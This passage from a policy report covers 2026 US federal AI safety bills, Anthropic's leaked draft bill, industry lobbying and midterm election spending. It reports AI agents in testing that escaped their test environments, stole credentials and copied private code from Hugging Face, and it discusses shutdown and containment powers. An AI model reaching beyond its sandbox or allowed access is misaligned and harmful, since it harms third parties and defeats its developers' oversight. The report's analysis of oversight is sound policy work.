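Moving quickly has also led states to pass rather weak laws, as California found after the Hugging Face attack. A federal floor would keep the advantages of both federal and state law, because developers everywhere would have the same minimum duties and states could fill any gaps they found. A federal ceiling makes sense only if the federal duties are strong enough to replace those the states might impose, but the June draft was not designed to prevent the release of dangerous models.

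### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Their leaders on AI had rejected the June draft, so a federal law that blocks stricter state rules and imposes modest duties has little chance of passing the new House. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

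Democrats cannot pass that standard alone, because they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and, if Trump vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Trump's litigation task force can also keep suing states without help from Congress.

The bargain has already become more favourable to the states. Obernolte and Trahan followed their draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for it, which would let more protective state laws stand. She had been under pressure over pre-emption since the spring, including from an advertising campaign in her own state, so the election was probably not the only cause.

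A federal floor would leave the courts or an agency to decide which law is more protective. New York requires incident reports sooner than the June draft did, but the draft covered a loss of control that harmed nobody, so a judge could reasonably find either more protective.

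## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: what Congress could require

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models they were testing had reached other people's computer systems. By November, members of the House had put forward three proposals that would let a federal official stop a model. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would also have outside evaluators judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. None has become law.

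### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and copied private code, and the company disclosed the attack on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had got beyond their test environments, but outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the disputed RubyGems incident.

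The known harm was small. Nobody is known to have died, and the theft of credentials fell far short of the $1 billion in damage that legislators use to define a catastrophe. People were alarmed by how little control OpenAI had over its own tests. No federal AI law required the company to tell anyone what had happened.

On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked its leaders to "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. The signatories agreed that the matter was urgent but had not yet agreed on a remedy, since they included a sponsor of each of the three proposals for stopping a model.

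### Three tiers of developer

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors must have settled nearly all of it beforehand. The earlier alarm over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably influenced it more than Hugging Face did.

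The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Two higher tiers depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each has all the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a model card with each new model; report critical incidents |
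| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department and disclose major owners; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a government-licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months |

A model card, which the bill calls a transparency report, describes what a model is for, what restrictions apply to it and how it performed in risk assessments. Registration only requires a company to file its details and pay a fee, so it is not a licence of the kind Altman proposed in 2023. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Each day would count as a new violation, so a developer that published its framework a month late could owe $30 million.

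Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill is aimed at a "handful of companies" and not at start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The tiers mostly achieve that, but they leave one odd gap. A company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would never need a risk framework or an auditor. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, started out with roughly that plan.

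A worse problem with the compute threshold is that officials could raise it by rule but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power. Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate puts GPT-5 below the threshold, in which case the bill would not have counted it as a frontier model.

### Following a plan and having a good one

California's law punishes a developer for breaking its safety framework but not for having a poor one. The FRONTIER Act would address both, at least for the largest companies. An auditor would check each year whether a developer had followed its framework. A licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were adequate.

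The evaluator's findings would set off a short exchange:

1. The evaluator sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days the developer tells the evaluator what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days the evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
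4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary of the findings and the evaluator's opinion.

After that, the July text doesn't clearly require the developer to make the corrections. It sets penalties for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. A company could truthfully tell the under secretary that its evaluator found its safeguards inadequate, and carry on. The attorney general could ask a court to make a developer follow its own framework, and the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but neither power directly enforces an evaluator's recommendation.

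The standard the evaluator applies is also debatable. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be ten deaths a year, and a developer could argue that the model's medical research would save more lives than that. Officials commonly weigh risks against benefits when regulating cars or medicines, using years of accident data and trial results. For AI models, estimates of both would be little better than guesses, and the people exposed to the accident might get few of the benefits.

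The developer would also choose and pay its evaluator. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest through licensing rules, and it would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether the new evaluation industry was independent of AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the government should instead do the evaluations at first, because no proper market for private evaluators exists yet.

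### Reporting a loss of control

All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, instead of the 15 days in the June draft. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. An article on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control of a model, require no harm.

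This would be a large improvement on California's law, under which state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The bill might have led OpenAI to report before the attack, since the company had already linked suspicious activity to a test in late June. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company under pressure to release a model would have a reason to read the phrase narrowly.

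Members of the public could also report incidents in confidence, so an employee could report directly to the government. Unlike the June draft, the July text contains no protection against retaliation. This omission is strange because two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack became public.

### How Commerce could stop a model

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the danger has to be present or impending. The process has four stages:

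1. **Provisional order.** The secretary can issue one on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger is too close. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
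3. **Final order.** This needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed, but only on a new finding.
4. **Court review.** The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The order stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would cover altered versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one. It would not apply to a third party who had already downloaded the weights.

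When Commerce imposed controls on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specifics. An order under the bill would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The secretary would also have struggled to justify a final order, because the evidence was a technique for finding software flaws, and Anthropic said weaker models had found the same flaws. But the controls lasted only eighteen days, and a provisional order of that length would have ended before a court could review it, except on a constitutional claim.

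The bill would also forbid any federal official, including the president, to use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. A company might then dispute in court which reason was the real one.

It is less clear whether the secretary could have halted the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The power covers models in training and internal use, which Chinese officials do not review under the Measures and over which the European Union's authority is disputed. The bill requires only a risk of catastrophe, so a secretary could have argued that hundreds of agents hacking their way across the internet might do a billion dollars of damage. But a cautious secretary would probably have waited for stronger evidence, which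 supports the complaint in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the government could see a lot but act only on large events.

### Which state laws would go

The July bill would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but for longer. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. A summary from Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The July bill's bar on state laws has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years.

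States could still pass laws on child safety, their own use of AI, and how businesses use AI on their customers. As written, the July text would override milder state rules on developers, those about disclosure, audits or incident reports. But it might even let states pass the toughest kind of law on developers, such as a cap on computing power for AI research or a ban like SB 1047's on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, because these laws don't fall into any of those three categories. A court might still find that they conflict with the federal scheme for other reasons.

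Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had judged the June draft the best federal framework yet, but harmful on balance because of its pre-emption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued for fixing the draft. The narrower version won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still asked for improvements.

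### The revisions of November

On 19 November Trahan proposed changes to the bill that match its weak points closely:

- **A federal floor** would let states keep or pass more protective laws on the same subjects.
- **Government assignment of evaluators** would stop a developer from picking the firm most likely to approve its safeguards.
- **Guaranteed access** would strengthen the evaluators' position inside the company. The July text already entitled them to unredacted records and systems, so the value of this change depends on the wording.
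- **Binding corrective orders** would let officials require a developer to fix a problem.
- **An Office of AI Security** would give the work a permanent home in the government.

The corrective orders matter most. Under the July text, officials would have had penalties for late or misleading paperwork and an emergency power for catastrophes, but little to address the problems in between, which include most of what went wrong at OpenAI. An official who learned that nobody was monitoring a hacking test would want to order the company to turn the monitors on without having to show that more than 50 people might be killed or seriously injured.

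A government that assigns evaluators to developers could send a friendly evaluator to a company it favours and a hostile one to a company that criticises it. Rotating evaluators by a fixed rule would reduce that risk and still keep developers from choosing their own.

### The kill switch and the SAFE AI Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn their companies at least $500 million a year.

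The bill's main addition is a requirement that companies maintain the technical means to obey an order to cut off users, suspend risky accounts or shut a system down completely. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, and an order to stop is much less effective if the company cannot find every running copy of its model. Companies would also have to preserve records, including model weights, after an incident. With better records, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack might have learned much more.

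Officials could choose a milder measure, such as slowing a model down or limiting access to it, before ordering a shutdown. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists several safety groups as supporters, including ARI and ControlAI. Homeland Security is a debatable choice, though. It has experience with cyberattacks on infrastructure, but the government's testers of frontier models work at Commerce, so Homeland Security would have to rely on Commerce's experts in an emergency.

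The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is still an outline. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published it on the same day as Trahan's revisions. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, add outside checks, and set a floor for state laws. It would also give the government "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

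Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". Less than two months earlier, Trump had praised the AI industry for policing itself. Maloy focused more on clear rules and Utah's freedom to set its own safeguards. Trahan's revisions also include a floor and stronger federal powers, so the two proposals now look close enough to merge.

The proposals differ most in how much they settle about an emergency:

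| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model is too dangerous? | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security | Federal government; the announcement names no official |
| On what evidence? | A preliminary judgement of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | Signs that a system could cause catastrophic harm | A "serious and immediate danger" |
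| How fast? | On delivery of the order | By emergency order; the announcement gives no timetable | By emergency action; the announcement gives no timetable |
| What appeal? | A hearing, then federal court | None described in the announcement | "Due process", without details |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | Civil penalties, with no amount announced |

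A much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit some systems altogether instead of waiting for an emergency.

### Putting CAISI into law

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law. The bill has made more progress than its rivals, but it would not let anyone stop a model. CAISI exists only by administrative decision, so a president can reorganise or rename it, as Trump has done. A statute would make it more secure, but would not necessarily give it the independence to publish results that embarrass the White House.

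The centre would find and measure dangers, but another official would have to act on them. Its findings alone would not restrict a developer, so there would be nothing to appeal against. Its value would therefore depend largely on the quality of its staff and how much access it gets to the models.

Money is the immediate problem. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, promised to work on the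 funding before a full House vote.

A centre with 20 good engineers could test a few models thoroughly, but it could not also license evaluators, read every incident report and advise the secretary on emergency orders. If Congress passes anything like the FRONTIER Act, it will have to fund many more staff than this bill does.

### Objections

Safety groups mostly think the July bill leaves too much to the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, carried by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a floor that preserves state laws. The July bill largely meets the request on audits but falls well short on state laws. It partly meets the request on standards, since officials would set minimum requirements for a framework but the developer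 would still choose its own risk thresholds. Trahan's revisions move closer to the groups' requests on all three points.

The industry's objections are harder to treat as one position. NetChoice warned that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets. The July bill lets companies redact published reports and impose reasonable security rules on evaluators. Much stronger protections would make the inspections useless. The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions could cost America its lead in AI. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

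Companies have a better argument against the emergency power. The president can fire the secretary at will, and the secretary would decide both whether to issue an order and, at the first hearing, whether it was justified. For up to 45 days, no court could review the order on ordinary legal grounds. In that time, an administration with a grudge could seriously damage a company, for example by suspending its new model the week a rival launches its own.

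Civil-liberties advocates have reason to share that concern, because the bill would require the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy within three days, but users might never learn why a service they relied on had disappeared. A judge could review a provisional order within a week or so, in private if necessary, and the secretary could still act at once. Civil rights groups also complained that the June draft did nothing about discrimination by AI systems. The July bill doesn't either, although it leaves states free to deal with it.

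### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a co-sponsor, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models during tests. The sponsors were still revising the bill in November.

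The SAFE AI Act has no bill text, and its sponsors are still asking experts for comments. The Kill Switch Act has been before the House since July. The CAISI bill has its committee's approval but still needs to pass the House and the Senate. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The Senate also faces a dispute over whether to set up a new committee for AI. A single committee could develop more expertise than several that each handle part of the subject. But it would take influence away from the senators who lead the existing committees and give the industry's lobbyists far fewer people to persuade.

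## When companies write the rules: draft bills, lobbying and election money

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic presents itself as the developer most willing to accept regulation, but safety groups found its draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The leak is unusually good evidence of how a frontier developer tries to shape the law, because American lobbying records show how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not what it asked for.

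### The framework of June 2026

The draft grew out of a policy paper. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the tests in Trump's order should be mandatory rather than voluntary, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline.

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, released with Amodei's essay, proposed duties for any developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover laboratories that have no sales but spend that much, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

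Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreement about how large the risks were. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

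The framework was weaker on accidents. A loss of control would count as a reportable incident only if it caused death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face that happened a few weeks later.

The framework listed options for giving an agency the power to stop a model. The agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases or restrict a model already in use. It might be able to act on its own authority, or it might have to sue. In an emergency, it might issue a provisional order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The framework took a firmer position on state laws, saying Congress should not override them without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

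### What the draft bill would do

The leaked bill turned these options into a single procedure, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describe from Politico's report:

1. **Registration.** Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
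2. **Report.** An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. **Petition.** If Commerce wants to block the model, it asks a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC.
4. **Decision.** The judge can block the model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

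No other federal agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the assessment is complete, so it is less strict than it sounds. Under this wording, an evaluator that noticed something alarming in the first week of a two-month review could wait until the end to report it.

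The draft kept some of the framework's ideas and dropped others:

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a developer? | Someone with no financial interest in it; licensing is an option | Anyone who registers and certifies their own fitness | A firm the government has licensed |
| Who can block a model? | Several options, with or without a court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
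| Which state laws would go? | None, unless the federal regime is very strong | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, plus any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

### The critics' case

Hashim, who read the leaked text, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

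Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the evaluators, arguing that without a licensing standard they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The bill would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, said a law that displaces state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

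The bar on state action also went further than the FRONTIER Act's. It would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which would have ruled out the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended a month later.

Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers as the draft, so the 50-casualty threshold, which much of the press coverage mocked, is a poor reason to prefer that bill. The two differ in how an official has to prove the danger, and to whom.

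### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything the company would like in law.

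Cimino compared the blocking procedure to the way officials deal with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He said the power to halt a model was "substantial" and needed protection against abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. The risk thresholds came from California's law, and he agreed it was probably time to review them. He said the government would keep its export controls and national security powers. He called for overriding state laws narrowly, in exchange for a national policy stronger than a state could adopt alone. He promised new wording to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

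Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison works against Anthropic. Under that law, the government can get a temporary order from a judge without notifying the employer, and the two sides argue the case afterwards. He thinks officials should be able to stop a frontier model in the same way, because some mistakes with such a model could not be undone.

Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable, given how Commerce shut down Fable 5 and how long the FRONTIER Act would let a provisional order run before ordinary court review. Making officials go to a judge first would be tolerable if the judge could act within hours on a preliminary showing. But a demanding standard of proof is a problem when the government's main evidence might come from evaluators whom the developer pays and nobody licenses. Anthropic had already published a better compromise in June, a provisional order that lapses unless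 a court upholds it.

### What Anthropic said in public

In September, while the draft was circulating, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The draft contained no such limit. Cimino said the idea was too new for the company to have worked out how to put it into law, which is plausible for an essay only weeks old. That reason does not explain the draft's wording on state laws, which departed from a position Anthropic had published in June.

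The company's account of the draft has also changed. In October a spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that on 7 December Amodei said his team had gone beyond its intended task and the company had made mistakes. He also said he had not read the text himself, even though the bill proposed who could shut his company down.

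By then Amodei (2026) had published a stricter outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

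Anthropic's private views seem to carry more weight with senators. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold, according to a report by the Washington news outlet Punchbowl. The financial news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed the report in October. Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority, so his support would have given the bill a real chance of passing. Outsiders don't know what the disagreements were about, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic held up a weak bill or a strong one.

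### What the other companies have asked for

OpenAI's requests to governments have changed with its circumstances. Altman proposed federal licences in 2023, when his company was well ahead of its competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and later that year it lobbied against SB 53. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California for stricter rules on testing. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

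In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Google asked for one national framework for frontier models in place of differing state laws. It also argued that a developer should not be responsible when a customer misuses its model, which would move much of the legal risk to the hospitals and banks that buy from Google.

Microsoft went furthest in 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft would have needed licences too, but it could have obtained them more easily than almost any other company, and its smaller cloud computing competitors might have struggled to get them.

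Meta has concentrated on protecting open weights. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code of practice. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a similar position, arguing that legislators should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. It says it speaks for "little tech", start-ups that it argues heavy rules would crush. It invests in many start-ups but also holds a stake in OpenAI.

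Nvidia's main concern is where it can sell chips. In 2025 it fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer their most advanced products to American customers before selling them to China, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales. AI companies therefore lobby on both sides of some questions. They agree most on replacing state laws with a federal one, but disagree about how strict it should be.

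### Lobbying budgets

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported about $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and roughly $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta spent around $26 million in 2025, more than four times as much as the two combined, though much of that concerned issues other than AI, such as children's safety on social media. Nvidia's spending rose from well under $1 million in 2024 to nearly $5 million in 2025, the year of the fight over chip exports.

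These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. They leave out lobbying in state capitals, advertising and grants to think tanks. They are also a poor measure of influence, because a developer's engineers can, at almost no cost, explain a model to a senator's staff in a way that few outsiders can.

### Two political networks

Far more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest one devoted to AI was Leading the Future, which Josh Vlasto co-founded in August 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It planned to spend $125 million to elect members of Congress who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor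 AI Safety* (2026). The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for a House seat in Manhattan.

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network, Public First. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, a sixth of what Leading the Future planned to spend. The candidates Public First promoted early on included Marsha Blackburn, the senator whose change of mind had defeated the moratorium on state laws. Carson also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups asking for a stronger FRONTIER Act. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and committed about $65 million to them.

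*Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a New York Times count that put AI companies' election spending, as distinct from plans and pledges, at $55.7 million or more by late September.

The money soon became a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for the House in North Carolina, for being backed by an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, also found the super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from voters of both parties.

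### The results in November

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First, which had received $20 million from an AI company, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

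*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the most detailed count, though it combines AI super PACs with those of the cryptocurrency industry, which also spent heavily. In the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the vote, the side the super PACs supported lost nine. Across those twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. They did much better in safe seats, where their candidates would have won without the spending.

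None of this shows that the advertisements backfired. Democrats won both chambers that night, so a committee that had backed Republicans in close races would have lost most of them whatever it said about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres, but voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party.

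Election spending can also influence legislators when it doesn't change who wins. A donation supporting a candidate in a safe seat may earn the donor a friendly hearing later, and a legislator who saw millions of dollars spent to defeat Bores might think twice before sponsoring a similar bill. The best sign that the spending failed would be the new Congress passing rules that the donors opposed.

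### Capture, and three claims that people confuse

Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules towards the interests of the industry they govern. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because it can keep competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry's own efforts caused the shift.

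Arguments about AI companies rarely meet that test, usually because they conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that a company benefits from a rule, that it shaped the rule, and that the rule is bad.

The easiest thing to show is that a company benefits from a rule, but this is also the weakest evidence that the company shaped the rule or that the rule is a bad one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei wants to slow a race his company, Anthropic, is winning, just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development might well preserve Anthropic's lead. That is a good reason to have someone else design the limit, which is Karpf's main point, but it doesn't affect whether slower development would be safer. Companies also benefit from rules they had no part in making. Baidu gains from China's power to block foreign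 chatbots, but China was blocking foreign websites long before those chatbots existed.

Drafts and amendments provide evidence of companies' influence on legislation. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024, and several appeared in the final text. Its 2026 draft is evidence only of an attempt at influence. Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act moved in the opposite direction, towards government-assigned evaluators and a floor for state laws.

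Whether a rule is bad depends on the alternatives, whoever wrote it. Letting evaluators certify themselves would be a poor idea even if a consumer group had proposed it. Having a judge review an order to shut down a model is defensible even though Anthropic would benefit.

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials pay attention to, and 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten pointed to companies' influence over academic research, and nine to their control of information that officials need. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

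The study identifies the channels of influence that experts worry about. Because it draws on only 17 interviews, it cannot measure how often each channel works, and experts may notice open lobbying more readily than quieter kinds of influence. Its most useful finding is that the experts mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Public debate has focused more on the opposite fear, that large companies will obtain strict rules to crush small ones.

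The late amendments to California's SB 53 fit the experts' worry well. They cut penalties, which benefited developers and left fines too small to deter a large one. The evidence that the industry obtained the cut is weaker, because it depends largely on one reporter's account of private negotiations.

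## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military use

A developer can control how people use its models faster through a contract than through lobbying. In February 2026 the Defense Department gave Anthropic three days to drop two contractual limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration tried to cut it off from the whole federal government and every military contractor. One federal court has ruled most of that campaign illegal, but another has upheld a narrower decision to keep Claude out of the department's own supply chain.

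### Two forbidden uses

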